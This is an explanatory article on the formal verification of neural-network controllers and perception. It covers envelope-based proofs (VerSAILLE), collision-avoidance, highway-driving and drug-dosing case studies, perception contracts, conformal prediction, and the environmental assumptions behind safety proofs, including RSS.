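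An absolute guarantee covers every disturbance within its bounds, including the worst possible sequence. A probabilistic guarantee allows some trajectories to fail, and the risk of at least one failure grows with repeated use. If each of 100 independent flights has a 1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%. A probabilistic guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances. If strong gusts are more common than assumed, the true risk may be higher than the proven bound.

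Abate also describes work that drops the solver and uses the training samples to derive a statistical guarantee. For example, the guarantee might be that, with 99% confidence, the certificate is wrong for at most 1% of new trajectories. It needs a confidence level because the samples may be unrepresentative. This method can work without equations for the plant, but it does not rule out failures, even in the model.

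### How VerSAILLE transfers a proof to a network

Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, notes that including a trained network directly in a theorem prover's model usually makes a proof without a time limit infeasible. The alternative is to prove the safety of a control envelope, a set of rules that may allow many different commands in each state. Teuber and colleagues' VerSAILLE method transfers the proof from the envelope to a network.

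The braking car from earlier shows how this works. The car has speed v, can brake at B = 8 m/s² and accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and makes a decision every ε = 0.1 seconds. First, an engineer writes an envelope and proves it safe in differential dynamic logic. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration a between −B and A if the car could still stop in time after one cycle:

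$$
\text{gap} \;\ge\; \varepsilon v + \frac{a\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a\varepsilon)^2}{2B}.
$$

A car that would stop before the end of the cycle needs a separate rule. The invariant is again that the gap is at least the braking distance, v²/(2B).

Second, a method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into an arithmetic condition on the current state and the new command, with no loops or differential equations. For the car, the condition requires either full braking or an acceleration that satisfies the inequality above. At 20 m/s with a gap of 27 metres, the network may hold the car's speed or brake, but not accelerate. At 26 metres it must brake at about 4 m/s² or harder, and at 25 metres it must brake fully.

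Third, an open-loop verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's command breaks this condition. The search must exclude states outside the invariant because a crash is unavoidable there and every network would fail.

If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the envelope allows every command the network gives inside the invariant, so the network inherits the envelope's guarantee for any number of decisions. The network therefore has a contract, which assumes that the state is inside the invariant and guarantees that the command satisfies the condition.

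The condition contains v², but most open-loop verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm Mosaic encloses the curves between linear pieces and passes the resulting questions to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the exact condition, which is manageable because a ReLU network is linear on the small region around the counterexample. Mosaic also groups related cases, so it produced about 19,000 questions in the aircraft study described below, where simply expanding the logic could have produced 39 trillion.

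### Collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to networks that give vertical advisories to pilots. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units. The envelope and invariant came from the ACAS X proofs by Jeannin and colleagues. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, within 8,000 feet vertically and 6 to 40 seconds from a near mid-air collision. It excluded the "clear of conflict" advisory.

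There was one case for each of eight previous advisories. The networks passed in the two cases where the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each of these proofs took about 20 minutes. In the other six cases, the software took between 2 and 83 minutes to find the first failure. It then listed all the regions of failure, which took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per case and produced 113,874 regions in total.

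In one failure, the network advises the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more after an earlier advisory to climb at 1,500 or more. This leads to a near collision six seconds later that the pilot could have avoided. Other failures may be less serious because, as in the comparison with the ACAS X table, an advisory can violate the condition even though a later one would still prevent a collision.

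The two successful proofs do not extend to climbing or descending intruders. With such intruders, a less thorough search found failures even when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend".

### Highway driving

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the same method to the ABZ'25 case study, a research challenge about highway driving. The organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator and trained networks. Prebet and colleagues modelled two cars in a single lane. The other car may accelerate or brake at any time within fixed limits, and the car controlled by the network may sometimes brake at less than full strength.

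If the network's car is behind, it must be able to stop at least one car length short of the other car's stopping point, even if it brakes at only its guaranteed minimum and the other car brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², and the car behind can rely on only 5 m/s². They need 56.25 and 90 metres to stop, so the distance between them must be at least 33.75 metres plus a car length. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the proof that the envelope prevents collisions.

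This proof did not apply to the supplied networks. In the specification, a network directly chooses whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The supplied networks instead raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the "brake" command lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car sped up.

Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their own network with the specified commands. The check found 14,917 regions in which the network broke the condition. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. The researchers attribute the failure largely to the simulator, in which other cars rarely brake hard and the brakes of the network's car always work at full strength.

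They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and made emergency stops much more common during training. For this network, they assumed that the brakes always work at full strength. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front, but the check found 11,059 regions of failure. Simulations based on those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking car in front.

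In 221 of these simulations, the car would have crashed even under full braking, which seemed to contradict the proof. The cause was the simulator's coarse time steps. When the researchers used finer steps, the car no longer crashed under full braking, but the network still caused a crash in almost all of these simulations.

### Drug dosing

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway et al., 2026) proves a similar guarantee for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Every 12 hours, it sets the dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

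The model treats the body as a single container. A dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

$$
C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right),
$$

where k_a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, k_e is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V_d is the container's volume. The contribution of each dose rises to a peak and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of these contributions.

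The invariant is that the concentration stays at or below a safe limit. The network preserves it if the present concentration plus the new dose's peak contribution never exceeds the limit. This condition is enough because, when each dose is given, the contributions of earlier doses have already peaked and can only fall. The peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output, and an ordinary verifier can check it.

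For example, suppose the body absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour, the volume is 50 litres, and the limit is 20 mg per litre. A dose's contribution to the concentration peaks after about 2.6 hours, at 77% of the dose divided by the volume. If the concentration is already 12 mg per litre, the network may give at most about 517 mg.

Sirman and colleagues checked the network's condition with Marabou, through a specification language called Vehicle. In the proof assistant Rocq, they proved that this condition keeps the concentration safe for any number of doses. Rocq checked every step of that argument but accepted Marabou's result as an axiom. A bug in Marabou, or in the translation from Vehicle to Rocq, could therefore invalidate the proof.

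The theorem also leaves out any drug that was in the blood at the start, because its total counts only the controller's own doses. The same argument should extend to this drug, as long as its amount only falls.

The patient model is also simple. It assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models divide the body into several compartments. They did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the safety property.

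### Choosing between the methods

To train a certificate, an engineer needs equations for the plant that a verifier can handle, but doesn't need to know an invariant in advance. In the other method, someone has to find an invariant and prove an envelope safe, which takes more insight, but the proof can be reused. A retrained network needs only a new open-loop check. Vancomycert's theorem covers a range of patients, although the network's check has to be repeated with each patient's absorption and elimination rates. The case studies assume that the network receives correct measurements.

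The certificate check is large because it combines the controller, the plant and the certificate. For the docking spacecraft, it contains the controller's 40 units once and the certificate's 60 units twice, before and after the step, for a total of 160. VerSAILLE's check contains only the controller, but it has to cover the whole invariant, and the number of on-off patterns again limits the size of the network. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 had 270 units. VerSAILLE cannot be used on a plant without a known envelope.

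A failed certificate check is hard to interpret. In the cart example, the violation at 0.63 metres came from a spike in V, while the cart itself was safe. If the training loop runs out of time, the engineer does not know whether the controller is unsafe, the certificate network is too small, or the training needed more time.

A failed envelope check identifies the states where the rule was broken and the command that broke it in each. Mitsch suggests using this information to retrain the network on those states, to divide the region and try to verify the parts, or to keep the network and override its commands where it is known to fail. An envelope can be stricter than necessary, so an engineer still has to work out whether the command would have caused harm. Prebet and colleagues did this by simulating the failures.

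## Learned perception and the missing specification

The proofs for learned controllers take the true state as the controller's input, such as the exact gap to the car ahead. A car with a camera has only an estimate of that gap, which a perception network computes from an image. If x is the true state, c the camera, h the perception network and π the controller, each step of the loop is

$$
\hat{x} = h(c(x,e)), \qquad x^{+} = f(x, \pi(\hat{x})),
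$$

where e stands for everything else that affects the image, such as sunlight, rain and the colour of the road. Engineers have equations for the plant f, and a verifier can in principle analyse the networks h and π. But c, as noted earlier, has no known formula.

An open-loop check of h alone avoids c but needs a specification. A natural one is that the network must report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. Verifying this requires a definition of the set of images that show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one. A colour image at the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels has more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and labelled photographs cover only a few of them. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that even a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, although the requirement that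 a car stay in its lane is clear.

Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, recommends treating the camera and the network as one component that takes the true state and outputs an estimate. The specification can then require the estimated distance to be within 2 metres of the true one. This specification doesn't mention pixels, but proving that the component meets it still requires c. The state must also include the pedestrian, because a model without pedestrians cannot represent the network missing one.

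### Robustness to small pixel changes

Many proofs about image networks need neither a camera model nor a definition of a pedestrian. They show that small changes to any or all pixels of one image change the network's output only a little. They do not show that the output is correct, since a network that returns a distance of 50 metres for every image is perfectly robust in this sense.

A bound on how much each pixel may change also permits the wrong changes. Suppose a fence with black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, fills the image. If the car moves slightly and the fence shifts by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The scene has barely changed, but a bound wide enough to include the new image would include every possible image.

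Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that many real effects have few dimensions. The height of the sun is a single number that can determine the brightness of thousands of pixels together, whereas a pixel bound lets each pixel vary separately.

### Putting a model of the camera in the loop

One way to supply the missing c is to compute images from geometry. Estornell and colleagues construct a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound, so that tools for state-based controllers can analyse the whole loop. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) does something similar for scenes made of Gaussian splats (coloured, partly transparent 3D blobs). It carries uncertainty about the scene and the camera through every step of the rendering. Both methods assume that the description of the scene is accurate.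 If the description omits a billboard, the proof does not cover images that contain it.

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, argue that an exact geometric mapping often does not exist in complicated real scenes, so they trained a network to generate the images instead. They studied how to keep an aircraft on a runway while it taxis at 5 m/s. A network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

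The team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator is trained to make them hard to distinguish. Here its inputs are the aircraft's state and two extra numbers, which are meant to capture differences between images at the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

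Joining the generator to the perception network gives one network that takes four numbers as input instead of an image. The researchers divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells and, for each cell, bounded the steering angle over all permitted values of the two extra numbers. They then used these bounds to enclose the aircraft's motion.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point away from the centre line. For starting headings within 10 degrees, the enclosure shrank to a small region near the centre line after 16 seconds and then stopped changing, so that region is an invariant.

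To make the analysis feasible, the team had to simplify the images and the generator. According to Cai, Fan and Bak, the original colour images had 200 × 360 pixels, and the controller used 8 × 16 grayscale versions, which reduced each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. The team also replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

The proof covers only images that this smaller generator can make. The researchers reduced the permitted range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because extreme values often produced flawed images, and this also reduced the set of images the proof covers. They measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce, and the worst match differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so these measurements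 don't show how well the generator can match images of another airport, or of the same runway at night.

The CLIPPER team has since improved both the analysis and the generator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* revisits the emergency-braking problem, which earlier tools had only partly solved. By combining forward and backward analysis with simulation and splitting, the team settled all 10,000 cells for the original grayscale generator. They proved 6,536 safe and found an unsafe run from each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors.

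They also trained a generator whose extra inputs represent physical quantities, such as lighting. The possible images then correspond to a stated range of conditions, which is easier to interpret than a range of arbitrary numbers. On a colour version of the problem, this generator matched unseen simulator images better than a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters. Using this generator, the team settled more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours and had yet to analyse almost all of the rest.

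The colour test used a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. In about 10 hours of computation per network, the team verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original. But the simpler network's average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original, so an engineer may have to accept less accurate perception to get a proof. The team also acknowledges that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces.

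### Bounding the perception error

Another approach assumes a bound on the perception error, so the proof can leave out images. The car from earlier travels at 20 m/s and may accelerate only if the gap to an obstacle is at least 27.51 metres. We assume that its speed reading is exact and that its estimate of the gap is never wrong by more than 2 metres. If the controller accelerates only when the estimate is at least 29.51 metres, the true gap is at least 27.51 metres whenever it accelerates, and the earlier proof still holds.

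The extra 2 metres make the car more cautious than necessary. When the estimate is 2 metres too short, the car brakes at any true gap below 31.51 metres. If the true speed could also be 0.5 m/s higher than the reading, the required estimate would rise to 30.84 metres.

Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a bound a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state. It has to meet two conditions:

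- **Conformance:** for every state and every environment in the stated ranges, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the closed loop is safe if the controller receives any estimate from M(x) at each step.

If correctness and conformance both hold, the real loop is safe. A verifier can prove correctness without images, but conformance involves the camera, so the researchers test it on samples. A larger M makes conformance easier and correctness harder. With an error bound of 20 metres, for instance, the braking car would need an estimate of 47.51 metres before it could accelerate.

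Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues used data to choose the centre of each set M(x), then made the set as large as safety allowed. They tested the method on a lane-keeping car and a robot that follows rows of corn. Under some conditions, over 90% of the network's estimates lay within the sets, but in parts of the state space the share was much lower.

Li and colleagues applied contracts to an aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and geometry gives the aircraft's position and orientation. The environment has two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm learns a contract from samples and computes the reachable set under that contract. If part of the set leaves the safe approach corridor, the algorithm splits the starting states, removes environments where perception works badly, and repeats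 the process.

After 12 rounds, the search found a contract that was provably correct for the remaining environments. It also revealed that sun glare at certain angles hid the runway points from the network at nearly normal brightness, which the researchers had not expected.

Conformance was 92.4% on about 40,000 samples, so about one estimate in 13 lay outside the contract. To bound the true rate p from the observed rate p̂ on n samples, Li and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality,

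$$
p \;\ge\; \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta .
$$

For 40,000 samples and δ = 0.1%, the correction is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate would be at least 91.5%. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. Testing the contract on fresh samples would be sounder.

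The safety theorem requires 100% conformance, so it does not apply to the real perception system. In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, 98.6% of the estimates conformed and every landing was safe, although one left the computed reachable set. Under the rejected conditions, 8 of 10 landings violated the requirement. For a racing drone with 12 state variables, the contract's conformance was only 72.4%, yet all 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions were safe. Occasional errors need not cause a failure if the next estimates let the controller correct course, but the proof does not cover that recovery.

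A contract can also be used in reverse while the car is driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) estimate which true states could have produced the network's output, then let the controller act on the riskiest of them. They tested this in 54 simulated driving scenarios, all of which were safe with perfect perception but only 9 of which were safe with the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average completion time by 2.8%. They traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was not in the estimated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

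### The worst error within a bound

The reachability game described earlier can find the largest error bound that a controller tolerates. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) keeps the controller fixed and lets an opponent choose the worst perception error within the bound at every moment. For a simple controller, the calculation also gives the sequence of errors that would cause a failure.

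Lin and colleagues returned to the taxiing aircraft and measured the perception network's errors on a test set of simulator images. An aircraft starting on the centre line was provably safe for 20 seconds with a bound that covered 99.68% of those errors, but not with one that covered 99.7%. They then adjusted how strongly the steering responded to each estimate and found controllers that stayed safe with the 99.7% bound.

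The bound excludes the largest 0.32% of errors. Suppose the network produces ten estimates per second and the aircraft encounters images like those in the test set. A 20-second run then contains 200 estimates, and on average 0.64 of them exceed the bound. The theorem does not cover a run that contains even one such error, although the error may be harmless.

In a second study, Lin and colleagues modelled a lunar rover whose position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction while its headlights are off. Turning them on resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. They calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and used the result to decide when to turn on the lights. They also simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each state, but these simulations missed many unsafe states because random errors rarely combine in the worst way.

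### Conformal prediction

In these studies, somebody has to choose the error bound. Conformal prediction derives one from data without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. An engineer collects n calibration images with known distances, computes the network's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. Let q be the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the sorted list, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then, for a new image with true distance d and estimate d̂,

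$$
\Pr\big(|\hat{d} - d| \le q\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha .
$$

With 999 calibration images and α = 1%, q is the 990th smallest error. The guarantee holds because the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 errors, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. With fewer than 99 calibration images, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so there is no finite bound at this level.

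This argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent samples from the same conditions are exchangeable, but frames from one drive generally are not, because each closely resembles the one before. Ten thousand frames from ten drives therefore contain much less information than ten thousand independent frames. An engineer can avoid this dependence by taking one random frame from each of many separate drives.

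The guarantee is also an average over all conditions in the data. If 5% of the frames come from night driving, and the bound fails on a fifth of those but never by day, it holds for 99% of frames overall but only 80% of night frames.

### One thousand frames

Suppose this method gives the braking car its 2-metre bound with 99% probability for each frame. At ten frames per second, the bound fails on average in 10 of the 1,000 frames processed every 100 seconds, whether or not the failures are independent.

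If failures were independent across frames, the probability that the bound holds in all 1,000 frames would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But independence is a poor assumption, since glare or a dirty lens can spoil many frames in a row. The probability of a drive without failures is 99% if all failures happen in one drive out of a hundred, when the lens is dirty throughout, and zero if every drive contains exactly ten bad frames. The 99% figure for single frames is consistent with all these cases, so it guarantees nothing about the whole drive.

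An error on a single frame can cause a crash. Suppose the true gap is 26 metres, but the network estimates 30. The controller accelerates for one cycle, which leaves the gap about 1.5 metres shorter than the braking distance. Even if every later estimate is perfect, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h. At a true gap of 40 metres, the same 4-metre error would be harmless.

The engineer could add a margin for bad frames. At 20 m/s, one mistaken cycle of acceleration uses up about 2.5 metres of the difference between the gap and the braking distance. Full braking only keeps that difference constant, so the losses from several bad frames in one approach add up even if the frames are far apart. A controller that must tolerate two bad frames needs about 5 extra metres. Its safety proof would assume that no approach contains more than two, which is another claim about perception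 that needs evidence.

A guarantee for the whole drive can hold without assuming anything about how failures cluster. If each frame fails with a probability of at most 0.001%, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 frames is at most 1%. But conformal prediction needs at least 99,999 exchangeable calibration frames to guarantee a per-frame failure rate that low.

It is often easier to treat each drive as one data point and record its largest error. With 99 exchangeable drives of this length, the largest error across all of them bounds the error throughout the next drive with at least 99% probability. However, one bad frame can make this bound useless. If the network once missed an obstacle at 30 metres and returned 100, the bound is at least 70 metres.

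### When conditions change

Suppose the engineer collected all the calibration data in clear weather, and 10% of the car's frames are now foggy. If the bound fails in 1% of clear frames and 50% of foggy ones, the overall failure rate rises from 1% to 5.9%. On a day when every frame is foggy, it is 50%. The conformal calculation cannot detect this increase because the calibration data include no foggy frames.

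The controller can also change which images the network receives. If the calibration images come from human drivers who usually keep a gap of 40 metres, few of them show the car ahead up close. A controller that follows at 25 metres will produce such views constantly, and the network may be less accurate on them. Errors can also reinforce each other, because overestimating the gap brings the car closer to the one ahead, where the next estimate may be worse.

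An engineer can collect new calibration drives with the controller that will be deployed. But the controller's threshold depends on the error bound. If the new drives give a larger bound, the controller has to keep a longer gap, which changes the images again. The engineer has to repeat the process until the drives collected with a controller support the bound it uses.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier perception contracts and similar methods give no guarantee once the distribution of images changes. Its method describes perception by ranges of probabilities. For example, the network might place the car in the correct cell of a grid with a probability between 0.87 and 0.93. A model checker then computes β, the highest probability of failure for any values within these ranges.

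Before using the system in a new environment, the engineer collects data there and estimates how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the old ranges. If this likelihood is 1 − γ, the engineer gets a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β. If the network finds the correct cell only 80% of the time in fog, enough foggy data will make 1 − γ very small, and the engineer will know not to rely on the old proof. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a waypoint-following task and a simulated car climbing a hill using camera images. It distinguished familiar environments from changed ones, but it required data from each.

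## Assumptions about the environment

A bound on perception error is only one of the assumptions behind a safety proof. Others are easier to overlook because an engineer can make them just by writing down a model. The cruise-control benchmark from the 2026 competition, which all four tools verified within seconds, contains examples of five common kinds.

| Kind of assumption | In the cruise-control benchmark | What would break it |
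|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The car ahead is 79 to 100 metres away, and neither car is accelerating | Switching on cruise control while closing in on a lorry |
| Physical parameters | The car's acceleration approaches the commanded value with a time constant of half a second | Worn brakes or a heavy trailer |
| Disturbances | None, so the road is flat and the air is still | A downhill stretch |
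| Conduct of others | The car ahead brakes at about 2 m/s², and nobody cuts in | An emergency stop |
| Timing | The network reads the state every 0.1 seconds, and its command takes effect at once | An overloaded computer |

The model contains no term for wind or slope, so it assumes that both are zero. Sasaki and colleagues describe another benchmark, a simple model of a car, which includes a disturbance to the car's acceleration but limits it to 0.0001. Over the ten seconds of the test, this disturbance can change the car's speed by at most 0.001, so the proof gives little assurance of safety in a real gust.

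Engineers have more control over some of these assumptions than others. They can prevent the software from engaging outside the permitted starting states and choose a computer that is fast enough. They have less control over the brakes, which they can measure but which will wear, and none over how hard another driver brakes.

### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract for a component is a pair (A, G). The component satisfies the contract if the guarantee G holds in every run in which its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. A brake supplier might guarantee a deceleration of at least 8 m/s² on the assumption that the road is dry. The engineer who verifies the whole car can then use this guarantee without knowing how the brakes work. A new brake can replace the old one without a new proof for the car if the new brake's contract has the same or a weaker assumption and the same or a stronger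 guarantee.

To join two components, an engineer has to show that the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the other. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) used this method to verify a simulated miniature racing car that measures its distance to the track walls with a laser scanner. They divided tracks into five kinds of segment (straights, left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns) and trained a separate network for each.

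For each segment, the contract assumes that the car starts in an entry region and guarantees that it reaches an exit region within a bounded number of steps, without hitting a wall. Ivanov and colleagues also proved that a car leaving any segment is in the entry region of whichever segment comes next. The car can therefore complete a track of any length built from these segments, although each reachability analysis covers only one segment. Another network classifies the kind of segment from the laser readings. The proof allows for misclassifications, because a sharp turn can look like a straight until the car is close to the corner.

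When contracts depend on each other in a circle, their guarantees can fail even if every component satisfies its contract. Suppose two components each copy their input to their output, and each one's output is the other's input. Both satisfy the contract "if the input is always 0, the output is always 0", but both outputs could be 1 forever. The guarantees do hold if each component outputs 0 at first and then copies its input with a delay of one step, because each output then depends only on earlier values.

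### Vacuous proofs

A contract is a statement of the form "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds", which is true whenever A is false. If nothing can satisfy A, a proof of the contract is vacuous, because the contract would be true for any G.

Assumptions can contradict each other by accident when several people write them. One engineer specifies that the brakes always achieve at least 8 m/s². A colleague who wants to include wet roads adds that tyre grip limits braking to 4 m/s². No car satisfies both conditions, so the tool can report "verified" for any property, including that the car never moves. The tool is still sound, since its answer is correct for the model it was given.

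The same mistake can go unnoticed in the controller of a hybrid program. If someone deletes the braking branch from the model of the braking car, the car accelerates until the gap becomes too small. The program then has no permitted next step, so the run ends before the car reaches the obstacle. A theorem prover would accept the safety statement because it covers only the runs that exist, although a real car would keep moving at more than 20 m/s.

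Engineers can ask the tool to prove a statement known to be false; if the tool succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. They can also ask for an example run that satisfies all the assumptions and comes close to danger, such as one in which a car stops within a metre of the obstacle. The program without a braking branch would fail this second test.

Neither check shows that an assumption ever holds in practice. The assumption "no other vehicle within 200 metres" is consistent, but it would almost never hold for a city taxi. An engineer can find this out only from records of real traffic.

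### Three verdicts that depend on an assumption

The braking car at 20 m/s may accelerate for another 0.1 seconds if the gap is at least 27.51 metres, provided that its brakes achieve 8 m/s². On a slippery road where they achieve only 4 m/s², the same formula gives

$$
2.01 + \frac{20.2^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 53.0 \text{ m}.
$$

A controller that still uses the old threshold can accelerate at a gap of 27.51 metres. Even if it brakes fully from the next decision onwards, the car hits the obstacle at about 14.3 m/s, or 51 km/h. The proof is still valid, because it assumes stronger brakes.

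In the VerticalCAS benchmark, whether the system is judged safe depends on how the pilot responds to advisories. VerticalCAS is a simplified version of ACAS X in which small networks issue a vertical advisory every second. The pilot's aircraft is already descending and starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder. It must stay more than 100 feet from the intruder vertically for ten seconds. After an advisory such as "do not descend", the pilot may accelerate upwards at 6/24, 7/24 or 8/24 of gravity.

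Some tools cannot efficiently follow every possible choice of acceleration, so the organisers let them fix it in advance at either the middle value or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest together. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the requirement with the middle acceleration and found a violation with the worst one. JuliaReach tested only the middle acceleration, so its results list this case as verified.

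Under the benchmark's equations, a difference of one twenty-fourth of gravity in how hard the pilot pulls up is enough to change the verdict. If the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the networks immediately tell the pilot to stop descending, the middle response keeps them at least 102.8 feet apart, while the weakest brings them to 97.7 feet after three seconds. That is not yet a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft are still about 22 seconds from meeting horizontally.

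For an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, both tools verified the requirement even when the worst response was chosen at every step. This result is weaker than the original requirement, which covers every sequence of choices. The worst response at one step may lead to a more helpful advisory at the next, so always choosing it may not produce the worst flight.

According to Lopez and colleagues, two results in the 2025 competition changed because the tool immrax treated the networks as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. In the pendulum benchmark, the controller has half a second to bring the angle down from as much as 1.175 radians to at most 1, and must then keep it between 0 and 1. The other tools that solved the problem verified this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a run that breaks the requirement. Lopez and colleagues say the result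 also changed in the attitude control benchmark, although in one passage of their report they credit immrax with a proof there.

A controller that reacts continuously can do worse than one that updates at intervals. Suppose a cart x metres from its target moves with velocity −x metres per second, and must get from 1 metre to within 0.6 metres in half a second. With continuous control, x shrinks to e^(−0.5), or about 0.607, so the cart fails. With an update every 0.05 seconds, the cart holds each speed slightly longer than it would under continuous control, and x is multiplied by 0.95 ten times. That gives about 0.599, so the cart passes. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a proof for one kind of timing holds for the other, even when the other seems easier.

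### How much to assume

Weaker assumptions would have avoided these problems. A proof could cover braking as weak as 4 m/s² and any response by the pilot, but the car would then have to keep almost twice the gap even on dry roads. If the proof must also allow other drivers to swerve at any moment, as in the traffic model mentioned earlier, there may be no safe action.

Stronger assumptions make a proof easier but are more likely to be false. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends looking for the weakest assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the machine can check while it runs. It also recommends that the machine be able to explain these assumptions to any human operator. These aims conflict, so an engineer may have to accept a stronger assumption than the proof needs. For example, "the road provides at least 8 m/s² of braking" is a weaker assumption than "the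 road is dry", which excludes many wet roads with enough grip. But a car can detect rain more easily than it can measure grip without braking hard.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known proposal for what a car may assume about other road users. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns the legal idea of a duty of care into distances a car must keep and responses it must make.

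For two cars in the same lane, let the rear car travel at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$
d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).
$$

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car never brakes harder than b_max. If the front car is stationary, the last term disappears and the formula becomes the braking car's rule from earlier, with ρ as the length of the control cycle.

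The required distance depends heavily on these numbers. In the table, both cars travel at 30 m/s and a is 2 m/s².

| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest braking | Response time | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 55 m |
| 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 36 m |
| 5 m/s² | Stops instantly | 0.5 s | 111 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 19 m |
| 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1 s | 77 m |

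A car designed on the assumption that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² may follow at 36 metres. If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind can hit it at about 49 km/h. A car designed to allow for the one in front stopping instantly has to stay 111 metres back. On a busy motorway, other drivers will keep moving into a gap that long, and the car will have to fall back each time.

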